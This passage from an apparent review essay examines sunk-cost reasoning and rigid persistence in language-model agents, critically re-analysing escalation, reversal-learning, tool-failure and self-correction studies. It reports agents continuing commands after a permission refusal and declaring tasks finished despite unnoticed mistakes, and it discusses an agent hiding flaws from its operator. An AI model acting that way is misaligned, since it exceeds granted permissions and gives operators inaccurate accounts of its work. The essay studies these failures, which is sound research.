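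Past spending can also be evidence of a project's value. Conversable Economist's *sunk costs why you should pay attention* (2011) describes a model of an investor who pays for a project in two stages and may forget the original forecast of its value. Suppose the first stage cost $8 million and the second will cost $5 million. A sensible investor who knew both costs would have started only if the forecast was at least $13 million. If the first stage had cost $1 million, a forecast of $6 million would have been enough, so the larger sunk cost suggests a more valuable project. An AI agent that resumes a task from a log without the original forecast could reason in the same way, but it should stop relying on past spending once it finds the forecast or learns something that overturns it.

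Another objection is that honouring sunk costs makes people more reliable. In an example from the Prindle Institute (2022), someone with this habit buys a concert ticket on Friday to make sure they go on Saturday, and shows it to a friend who doubts they will come. Ryan Doody, in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, adds that people want to hide flaws that would make them less attractive as teammates, which can push them to honour sunk costs. These benefits also lie in the future, so they fit the second premise. Hiding flaws is a poor reason for an AI agent to continue, since its operator usually needs to know about its mistakes. The agent also doesn't need to give weight to past investment in order to coordinate with others, since a partner relies on its plan however much the agent has already put into it.

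Thomas Kelly makes a stronger claim in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), that honouring sunk costs can be rational because what we do now can redeem what someone did earlier. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of a person who prefers that other people's sacrifices for a valuable end not be in vain. Finishing the work can determine whether those sacrifices achieved anything. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) agrees that such past investments can matter, but denies that they are sunk costs while the agent can still change their significance.

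The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "sunk". On both views, past investment counts as a reason to continue when someone cares about what becomes of it, so a robot with no such concern has no such reason. An agent that works for a person may still have to respect that person's concern. If a user wants help finishing a late parent's novel, pointing out that a new novel would be easier to write doesn't help.

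### What Staw measured

Research on escalation began with an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) describes the experiment and adapts it for a language model. The participant plays a financial executive who gives research money to one of a company's two divisions, learns how that division has done, and then divides a second sum between the two. In another condition, someone else has made the first decision. Staw found that people put the most into the division funded first when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

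This comparison tests the effect of responsibility, because the company has spent the same amount whoever made the first choice. People who cared only about the money already spent would invest the same in both conditions. Staw's result therefore suggests that people were trying to justify their own decision, a different motive from not wanting to waste money.

### The same task with a language model

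Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In 2,000 of them, the model decided alone how to divide $20 million after a first investment of $10 million. It gave the division it had first chosen an average of $4.65 million if that division had failed and $14.41 million if it had succeeded. When a predecessor had made the first choice, the averages were $5.18 million and $14.19 million. The model cut funding for failing divisions, and cut slightly more when it had made the first choice itself, the reverse of what Staw found.

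The instructions may explain part of this. To make the model responsible, the prompt included warnings that senior management was watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgement. These warnings could have made it more cautious. Staw's participants instead wrote their names on the case materials. The model may also have recognised a famous experiment from its training data.

In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and had a plan for the second. The paper states that the model supported escalation in 26% of cases, but this figure averages its support for every plan, including the plan to move the money elsewhere.

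| Result of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Model supported the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Reinvest in the same division | 5.6% |
| Success | Move to the other division | 85.8% |
| Failure | Reinvest in the same division | 0% |
| Failure | Move to the other division | 12.6% |

Only the third row tests whether the model supports escalation, and the model never did in 500 trials. The other rows are hard to interpret because the model supported leaving a successful division far more often than leaving a failing one. It may have judged the plans on some other basis, or the scoring may have been wrong.

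#### Peers and personas

In one experiment, two AI agents discussed a failed investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated their commitment to it in 99.2% of 251 trials when they were equals, and in 46.2% of 249 trials when one made the decision and the other only advised.

The gap is large, but it is unclear what the agents did with the money. The paper does not define how large an investment counted as escalation. Its table lists the average share given to one division as 0.462 and 0.992, the same figures as the escalation rates. Those averages would combine to about 0.73, but the paper reports an overall average of 0.487. Barkett and colleagues also did not apply the same yes-or-no measure to a single agent, so the result does not show how much the discussion added.

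In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. On average, it gave that division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. But the executive also had stock options tied to the division, a job at risk, a divorce under way and a child's tuition to pay. Someone in that position has a financial reason to favour the division, regardless of any past support for it. Tying the options to the other division, while keeping the twenty years of support, would help to separate the two motives. Barkett and colleagues instead compared the result with an even split, and did not run the same task without the persona.

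The model also often repeated the same answers in these trials. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least about half of the answers were one of these two figures. The 2,000 trials therefore provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent answers would.

#### Other single decisions

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether a sentence about earlier investment made the model gpt-oss-120B more likely to continue a project. The sentence changed how often the model continued by less than two percentage points in each of 12 versions of the task, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites a test of eight models that found weak or negligible effects. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects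 when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

Bose's scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so they could detect only a large bias. If stopping is better by $10 million, a model that treats past spending as a $2 million reason to continue will still stop. A more sensitive test would make the two options almost equally good.

### Persisting with a goal over many turns

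Investment scenarios involve only one or two decisions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) also uses a game in which progress builds up over many turns. Eleanor Holton and colleagues had developed the game to study why people persist with goals they should drop. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each net can hold only one kind. Every turn offers a different number of each. Choosing the same kind again adds to the net, while choosing another kind empties it first. A full net earns a point.

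Suppose a net needs 20 animals and already holds 12 crabs. If crabs now come 2 at a time and octopuses 10 at a time, finishing with crabs takes four more turns. Starting again with octopuses takes only two, so the player should throw the crabs away.

A program calculates how much the player would gain by abandoning the current goal. The indifference point is the gain at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is 0 for an ideal player and positive for one who stays too long. The table gives averages over 40 runs for each model.

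| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched too rarely to have an indifference point. It abandoned a goal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, gave up too early. Gemini and Qwen persisted about as much as people did, but Qwen filled fewer nets, perhaps because it chose worse alternatives when it switched.

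A positive indifference point means that the player persists more than its progress justifies, because the calculation already accounts for the animals in the net. It doesn't show why the player persists, which may be because it gives weight to past effort, misjudges the alternatives or repeats its last choice.

Claude's behaviour in the paper's main experiment points towards repetition. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions and tried to find its recipe. Claude chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, but got the recipe right only 7% of the time. Each potion had at most 24 possible recipes, so a player who kept to one potion and tried each recipe once would have found the right one within 24 tries. Claude's favourite potion was the first on the list in every run, which past effort would not explain.

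### Agents that inherit a failed search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested agents on a task closer to practical work. Each question was about fictional people and organisations, and answering it meant following a chain of four documents. Another chain led to a dead end. In the main condition, the agent's context already contained ten searches along the dead-end chain. In a neutral condition, it contained ten searches of unrelated documents, with the same format and nearly the same length. In a third condition, it contained no searches. The agent could then make 12 tool calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted it as having switched if at least one search returned mostly documents from the useful chain.

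Let *p*₀, *p*_N and *p*_D be the switching rates with no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history. The total drop in switching divides into two parts:

*p*₀ − *p*_D = (*p*₀ − *p*_N) + (*p*_N − *p*_D).

The first part is the effect of having a long history, whatever it contains, and the second is the effect of what the dead-end history contains. For Qwen3-Next the three rates were 100%, 87% and 23.5%, so the first part was 13 points and the second was 63.5. In seven other models the second part was between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and those models still switched in more than 80% of trials. MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect.

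The failed search clearly influenced what most of the agents did next, but the effort spent on it may have played no part. Unlike the neutral history, a dead-end history mentions names that can prompt further searches. Qwen3-Next also switched much less often after only two dead-end searches, when there was little past work to protect. Both results would occur if the agents' choices depended on the earlier text.

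Xiao and Yu also gave agents notes on the earlier work and told them it was either their own or a previous assistant's. They tested ten models this way and detected no difference in switching in any of them. Responsibility for the earlier choice, which increased investment in Staw's experiment, apparently had little or no effect here.

In an exploratory version, the researchers rigged the first five pages of results so that the agents carried out the failed searches themselves. Many agents stopped before they reached an unrigged page. Among those that reached one, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched about half the time and the other models at least three-quarters of the time. This version had no matched control, so it does not show whether the agents' own failed searches made them less likely to switch.

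### How to isolate past investment

A direct test would give two agents the same remaining work, leads and evidence, but tell one that reaching this point had taken 10 tool calls and the other that it had taken 100. The instructions would state the value of finishing, so that neither agent could infer it from the number of calls. Continuing would be only slightly worse than switching. If the second agent continued more often, past investment would be the likely cause. Bose's experiment comes closest to this design and found almost no effect, but it used scenarios where stopping was clearly better.

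Until a test like this finds a difference, sunk cost is a poor explanation for the rigidity of AI agents. Dependence on earlier text and a tendency to repeat choices can explain most of the persistence in these experiments, and the persona's financial incentives can explain much of the rest. So telling an agent to ignore sunk costs probably wouldn't help much if it keeps searching in the wrong place because its context is full of names from that place.

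## What agents do when events contradict their plan

An agent can fail at several points between receiving contrary evidence and choosing a better action. When the red lamp lights up over its door, the delivery robot may not detect it, or may take it to mean that someone is cleaning. It may conclude that the door is locked but walk towards it anyway. Or it may accept that the route is blocked and return to its charging dock, although there is a detour. The parcel fails to arrive in all four cases, so they all count the same in a success rate. Researchers have found examples of each failure in agents built on language models.

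### Mistakes the agent does not notice

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. The second condition excludes choices that turned out badly only because the agent lacked information.

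After its first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs it never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6% it moved on to new actions or declared the task finished. When the agent noticed the mistake, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing had visibly failed, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Rahman and colleagues see uncorrected first mistakes as the main danger. But only 13.7% of these runs showed all three signs (no recovery, no notice and carrying on), and those look most like blind persistence. In many of the others, the agent detected a problem but could not fix it. The figures also apply only to runs with an identifiable first mistake. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually with no single turning point, so reconsidering at any one moment would not have been decisive.

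Noticing a mistake is often not enough to solve the task. Software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time, while agents in a terminal usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Tests show software agents whether a repair worked, but agents in a terminal often get no such feedback. The tasks also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

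#### Where repeated actions come from

Two language models sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into 78 types. Faulty actions made up 45.1% and faulty planning 24.0%. Rejected commands and repeated actions were among the most common types, but they mostly resulted from earlier mistakes. Only 35% of the action mistakes were new faults, compared with 69% of the reasoning mistakes. An agent that keeps issuing a failed command may therefore be acting on a false belief it formed several steps before, and stopping the repetition would not correct that belief. The two models agreed moderately on which mistakes were new (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and poorly on the exact type (0.30).

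Mistakes also clustered. In software work, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading from step to step, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a similar pattern. For example, 1% of steps might be wrong in nine-tenths of runs and 50% in the rest, with no mistake affecting the next step. Across all runs, 3.6% of steps would still be wrong after a correct step and 43% after a wrong one. The classification of individual mistakes as new or inherited is better evidence that errors spread.

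*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), by Wang, Bai and colleagues, describes similar cases from more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models. In one, the agent received a message refusing a command for lack of permission, but went on to issue commands that depended on it. In another, a database's columns had been renamed, but the agent kept using the old names in its queries because it did not look at the columns again. Planning and memory problems made up a growing share of failures as tasks became longer, so an agent may also notice something and later forget it. A language model classified the causes of failure, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones on 40 runs.

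#### Web agents that try the same thing again

A web agent that keeps clicking the wrong button may still have a good plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) evaluated planning and execution separately on 104 tasks on live websites, using three small models from 2025: gpt-5-nano, claude-haiku-4.5 and gemini-flash-2.5. Each model first wrote a list of subgoals, then tried to achieve them by clicking and typing, and replanned if a subgoal failed after several attempts. The models' main weakness was execution, or turning a subgoal into the right action on the page.

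Such an agent repeats itself partly because its software calls for a new plan only after several failures. Replanning once, using what the agent had learned from its first attempt, substantially improved task success. The models could therefore use some of the contrary evidence once a separate step required them to. Their new plans resembled human plans slightly less than the old ones had. For plans written in ordinary language, exact matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1% of the human steps.

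### Losses that look like bad luck

An agent can notice an unwelcome result and dismiss it as chance. Psychologists study this with reversal learning, in which a player learns which of two options gives the better reward and the experimenter then swaps the rewards. They call it perseveration when the player keeps choosing the old option after feedback shows that it is no longer the better one.

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 choose repeatedly between two planets, with each choice winning or losing 100 coins. At first, one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. Later, either both won half the time or the two planets' original odds were swapped. The odds changed once the model had made the target choice in at least 7 of the last 10 trials, or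 after 16 trials if it had not. The three sets of odds followed a fixed cycle in one version of the task and a random order in the other. Each model played each version 200 times, with 250 trials each time.

The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change several times and a list of every earlier choice and result, so the models had the evidence and an indication of what it might mean. After a win, they repeated their choice more than 93% of the time. The table shows the other results, with the fixed cycle first and the random order second. The human figures are for reference and come from a single version.

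| Player | Switched after a loss | Choices of the old option before switching | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5%, 3.8% | 19.6, 27.4 | 84, 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.5%, 21.0% | 7.2, 10.1 | 126, 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1%, 20.9% | 7.3, 10.9 | 120, 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

Staying after one loss is often right. Suppose a player is 90% sure that its planet still wins 80% of the time rather than 20%. A loss is four times as likely if the planet now wins only 20% of the time, so one loss reduces the player's confidence to 69% and a second in a row reduces it to 36%. Switching less often than people do is therefore not a mistake in itself. DeepSeek's rate is harder to justify, because if it had a 3.5% chance of switching after every loss, it would stay through five losses in a row 84% of the time.

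Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that a model can earn a high payoff while adapting rigidly, but the payoffs were not high. The two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so a player who chose by tossing a coin would win 125 times on average. DeepSeek won less often than that in both versions, and GPT-5.2 won less often in one.

They also conclude that unpredictable changes make models more persistent, because the models stuck with the old option for longer in the random order, but the way they count perseveration could produce this result. They count how long a player keeps choosing the planet that was better the last time the two differed. In the random order, a quarter of the periods they score are ones in which the same planet becomes better again after the two were equal. Staying with that planet is correct, but they count it as perseveration. DeepSeek's averages are also longer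 than the 16 trials a period can last, so they must include choices made after the situation had changed again. Its very low rate of switching after losses is better evidence that it was the most rigid of the three.

#### Different reasons for staying

To look for causes, the researchers fitted a learning model to the choices. In its simplest form, a player keeps an estimate *Q* of each option's value and updates it after a result *r* (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss):

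*Q* ← *Q* + η(*r* − *Q*).

The learning rate η can differ between wins and losses. In the fixed cycle, DeepSeek's rate for losses was 0.026 and Gemini's was 0.26. Starting from an estimate of 0.5, one loss would lower DeepSeek's to 0.46 and Gemini's to 0.11. By this account, DeepSeek hardly learned from losses. Gemini learned from them, but it almost always chose the option with the higher estimate, even when the two were close. GPT-5.2 was in between. Wang, Ward and Zhang caution that these numbers describe behaviour within their model and may partly reflect other causes.

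The models had to reply with a single letter, so the results describe choices made without visible reasoning. An agent that writes out what its losses imply might do better.

### When a tool stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applies the same kind of test to an agent's tools. Ye gave agents 15 tools for scheduling meetings, in three groups of five. All the tools did the same job, but only one group worked at any time, and calls to the others returned a bare failure message. The working group changed without notice after turn 15 of a 90-turn session, and could change again after turns 40 and 65. In control runs, the same group worked throughout. Ye ran each sequence 16 times with each of four models, which are newer than those in the reversal-learning study.

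The table shows what happened after turn 40 when nothing changed and when a group of tools that had never worked before became the only one that worked. A turn counted as completed if the agent called at least one working tool and any supporting tools it needed, and took no forbidden action.

| Model | Calls to working group, no change | Calls to working group, new group | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, new group |
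|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 17% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 40% | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 70% | 23% | 80% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 25% | 98% | 87% |

Gemini missed 20% of turns in the control, where nothing changed, so the change did not cause all of its later failures. The change itself lowered completion by about 40 percentage points for Gemini and MiMo, 28 for DeepSeek and 11 for GPT-5.5.

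GPT-5.5 sent only a quarter of its calls to the new working group but completed 87% of turns, because it usually called that group along with others that failed. Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest scores, averaging 0.14, although it completed more turns than the other models when a new group took over. An agent can therefore score low because it wastes calls as a precaution, rather than because it never tries the tool that works.

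The other three models were more rigid. In at least half of the periods after a change, they called the same combination of groups on every turn, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek tended to settle on one group early in the session. Almost all its later calls succeeded if that group was the one that worked, and almost none did otherwise.

A failed call is stronger evidence here than a loss in the planet game, because the tools did not fail at random. The agent could also see the alternatives. When Ye added an instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure, GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose to 0.86, about six times its earlier score, and DeepSeek's almost doubled to 0.74. Evidently these two models could adapt but had not been doing so without the instruction. MiMo and Gemini hardly improved, and it is unclear whether they were rigid or unable to follow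 the rule.

An agent's beliefs about its tools also matter. In two other domains, Ye described the groups either as rival providers or as parts of one service. For cloud storage, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when it thought they were parts of one service, and about one per turn when it thought they were rivals. The scheduling descriptions were neutral, so some of GPT-5.5's extra calls there may reflect uncertainty about what the groups were for.

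### A coherent story taken for fact

An agent can also explain contrary evidence away. *Let It Go* uses the term "narrative lock-in" for an agent's tendency to mistake a fluent, self-consistent account of events for established fact. The account becomes part of the agent's record of the task and then influences how the agent plans, acts and interprets evidence.

Suppose an agent investigating a website crash decides that last night's update caused it. The agent then finds an error logged before the update, takes it for an unrelated fault, and spends the next hour undoing the update. Each step makes sense if the update caused the crash. A second model that reviews the agent's notes may approve them, because the notes present the cause as settled. *Let It Go* gives one reason why user corrections, critics and reflection often fail to get the agent to abandon its plan: they may start from the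 same false premise.

The evidence for narrative lock-in comes from experiments designed to trigger it in four models across eight kinds of task. *Let It Go* describes the results as preliminary but concludes that the pattern is reproducible. The experiments show that lock-in can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

It is also hard to show that a coherent story makes an agent persist, because a false statement in the context can mislead a model without any story around it, as the work on bad beginnings found. A good test would give one agent a false claim with a coherent explanation and another the same claim alone, in texts of equal length, and then show both the same contrary evidence. If the first agent kept the claim longer, coherence would explain part of its persistence. Otherwise, dependence on earlier text would be enough to explain it. Narrative lock-in plausibly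 describes some failures, but the case for treating it as a separate cause is currently weak.

### Acting against a correct belief

An agent might interpret evidence correctly and still act as though it had not. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for this in gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from 2025. In a 9-by-9 maze drawn in text, the model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

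They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then inferred how much the model valued each situation from the moves it made. If *b* is the estimated belief and *g*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the situation that action *a* leads to from state *s*, the belief–action gap for the chosen action *a* is

*R* = max over *a*′ of E_b[*g*(*s*, *a*′)] − E_b[*g*(*s*, *a*)].

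E_b is the average over the states that the belief allows. The formula compares the chosen move with the best single move given that belief. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent is in a cell where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it is in a cell where those values are reversed. Moving right is worth 0.8 on average and moving up is worth 0.2, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

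The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move before reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In the decisions where every probe was correct, the gap fell from 0.514 to 0.288. The model's moves thus became more consistent with its estimated beliefs, although the beliefs became harder to read. In situations absent from their training data, the probes identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1% after.

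Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly about the maze. In three cases, it moved into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked. They then tracked the model's preferred move and its answers to six questions about the current situation as it reasoned. The preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of these cases (2.1%), at least one answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. In 161 cases, the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those, all six answers stayed correct.

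#### Whether the model knew better

These results show that a model can give a correct answer about the maze and still make a move that does not fit it. It is less clear whether the model knew the answer when it chose the move. The researchers asked their questions separately from the decision, so a question about the wall may have led the model to work out something it had not considered while choosing. A model can also know where the walls are without knowing the shortest route, so some of the 66 changes may have been ordinary planning errors.

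The size of the gap depends on the inferred values, which predicted the model's moves poorly. In unseen situations, they predicted 29.2% of moves correctly before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The gap could have shrunk partly because the inferred values fit the moves better after reasoning, since values that predict moves more accurately also make those moves look more consistent.

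The written reasoning strongly influenced the move. Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then forced the model to choose. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move on that map only 13% to 17%. The map was in the prompt throughout, so the model had the information to reject the reasoning. But it could not think further before choosing, and Zhou and colleagues found that a model asked for an immediate answer usually repeats a false hint that it would later correct.

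Okcu and colleagues had less success when they edited the model's activations. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push did. They note that other interventions might work better, so the information they edited may still affect the choice.

At each step the model saw the current map but none of its earlier moves. Its context contained no earlier plan, so the study shows that the model failed to use current information but cannot show that it persisted with a plan from one step to the next.

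### Failing to find another way

An agent may accept that its plan has failed but be unable to find another. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests backup planning with 830 questions about databases and 4,450 lookup functions. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The researchers disabled a function to make the agent's first approach fail, then told the agent in an error message that the function was unavailable and advised it to try another. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

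| Model | No failure | Function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its accuracy, mainly because the agents failed to find the right function rather than because they persisted with the disabled one. They had to find functions through a search tool, and in 53% to 66% of the failures the right function never appeared in the results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent did not use it. When the researchers gave Qwen only the three functions needed for a question, with no search required, disabling one lowered its accuracy only slightly. This is consistent with an agent that is willing to change its plan but cannot find an alternative.

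All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the main experiments included no reasoning models. Larger models scored higher overall but did not lose a smaller share of their accuracy when a function failed.

#### Blocked paths in newer models

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models on 327 shopping-related tasks with 1,665 tools. Each task needed at least five different tools, which the agent had to find by searching, within a limit of 100 turns. The researchers blocked some of the useful tools but always left at least one path to the answer. A blocked tool might return an error, return nonsense such as a refund status of "tuna", or be replaced by a similar-looking tool that did something else.

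GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was blocked, around 30% when only one path remained, and 11.4% when that path was the longest one. Much of the drop from around 30% to 11.4% probably comes from having to find and complete a longer route, since the route's length should matter little if the only difficulty were letting go of the first plan. Agents also did especially badly when a tool failed without an error message, which fits the evidence that they seldom notice mistakes on their own.

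An agent can fail one of these tasks by giving up, submitting a wrong value or searching until its turns run out, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between these failures. Only the last involves persistence, and even then the agent persists with the goal and may be trying new ways to reach it. An agent that submits a wrong value has stopped looking too soon, perhaps because it trusted a misleading tool's output.

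Giving up can be reasonable. The researchers knew that every task had a solution, but the agent could only estimate its chance of finding one. If it estimates a 30% chance of finding another route within 20 more calls, the search is worthwhile only if success is worth more than about 67 calls. A user may also prefer an honest report of failure to a wrong refund status.

Wang, Hager and colleagues tested the opposite case by giving agents questions they could not answer with the functions available. Llama 3.3 often gave up before it ran out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally carried on. An agent that gives up easily will do well on impossible tasks and badly on difficult but solvable ones, so a test needs both kinds to show whether an agent knows when to stop.

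## Ways to make language-model agents change course

Developers have tried to fix these failures by asking the agent to review its work, checking its actions against a plan, returning it to an earlier state, and changing what it remembers. These remedies help most when they give the agent something it lacked, such as a test result or an undamaged copy of a file. Most of them can also do harm, by leading the agent to abandon a sound plan or by hiding damage it needs to repair.

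### Asking the agent to review its own work

The simplest remedy is to prompt the agent to look for mistakes, or to call a model a second time as a critic. Neither adds evidence, so a critic that starts from the agent's false premise may approve the same plan. If the delivery robot has wrongly noted that the red lamp means someone is cleaning, a critic that reads only its notes has no reason to question the route.

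*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early research on whether language models can correct their own errors. In 2024, Jie Huang and others found that when models reviewed their answers without outside feedback, accuracy often did not improve and sometimes fell. The same year, Gladys Tyen and others found that models could repair an error if someone told them where it was, but could not find it themselves. When self-correction has worked, the model has usually had outside help, such as the result of running its code.

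Chen and colleagues then tested whether it matters who appears to have made the mistake. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. The table shows how often each model named the claim and rejected it, in 30 trials per condition.

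| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Models flagged the claim more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere, although the increases for gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, could be due to chance. Part of the effect comes from repeating the claim and setting it apart from the surrounding text. In one model, setting the repeated claim apart without attributing it to anyone also raised the flagging rate, and the memory label raised it further.

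Flagging more errors did not lead to more correct answers, because models often ignored the wrong claim and silently worked out the right result. Chen and colleagues therefore present relabelling as a way to expose errors. Relabelling can also backfire if the model is told to trust the claim without checking it. Models adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time, but this instruction removed their resistance.

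#### When a critic does harm

A critic also raises false alarms. Let *q* be the share of plans that are flawed, *t* the chance that the critic flags a flawed plan and *f* the chance that it flags a sound one. If a revision repairs a flawed plan with probability *r* and spoils a sound one with probability *b*, the critic changes the success rate by

*qtr* − (1 − *q*)*fb*.

Suppose a critic flags 60% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones, and that the agent's revisions fix 30% of the flagged flawed plans but spoil 40% of the flagged sound ones. For a weak agent with 70% flawed plans, the critic raises the share of sound plans by about 10 percentage points. For a strong agent with 10% flawed plans, the same critic lowers that share by about 5 points, because only 25% of its warnings are correct, compared with 88% for the weak agent.

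In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) studied SE-Agent, a method that critiques and revises an agent's whole runs. The share of its warnings that were correct fell from 99% to 49% as the underlying model became stronger. With Claude Opus 4.6, 40 of the 95 corrections that followed false alarms lowered the score. On travel-planning tasks, SE-Agent raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 35.2% to 41.9% but lowered Opus 4.6's from 86.0% to 82.8%.

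### Why small models repeat a call that has just failed

When a tool call fails, most agent software adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this makes the model less likely to repeat the call. If *C* is the context before the attempt, *a* the failed call and *o* the error message, the corrective gain is

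*G* = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*).

A positive gain means the record of the failure made the call less likely. The gain was negative in all six models tested, which are very small (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). With four calls to choose from, the probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received. The model was almost as likely to repeat the call as it had been with the error message, so most of the rise (83%) came from having the call's wording in the context. The error message itself had a small effect, in the right direction for program repair but not for tool calls.

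Telling the model not to repeat a failed call did not reduce repetition, because the call's wording stayed in the context. Deleting the call and trying again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had produced the failure. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong worked better. This removed 76% of the effect and stopped exact repeats when the model always chose its most likely next token. Software can also block the model from writing the same call again.

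Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out a required argument, so the models were unlikely to have written them. A call that a model chose itself would start with a higher probability, so the rise might be smaller. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) cites a separate report that smaller models often repeat invalid calls after an error, but the copying effect weakens as models grow. Instructions may also work better in larger models, as they did for GPT-5.5 in Ye's tests.

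### Checking actions against a plan

An explicit plan gives the agent something to compare its results with. PIVOT adds four prompts to an agent's run:

1. Before using any tool, the agent writes a plan that lists the information it needs, the tools it will use and what might go wrong.
2. After every three rounds of tool calls, it compares the results with the plan and decides whether to change the remaining steps.
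3. If a call fails, it has to explain why and try a different approach. This prompt appears at most three times.
4. Before answering, it checks its answer against every requirement in the request.

In one form of plan repair, the agent in principle finds the earliest step that the evidence contradicts, keeps the steps before it and rewrites the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions with Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the agent judged for itself whether it had met the requirements. In the other, the benchmark's own scoring program showed the agent which requirements it had missed, but not how to meet them.

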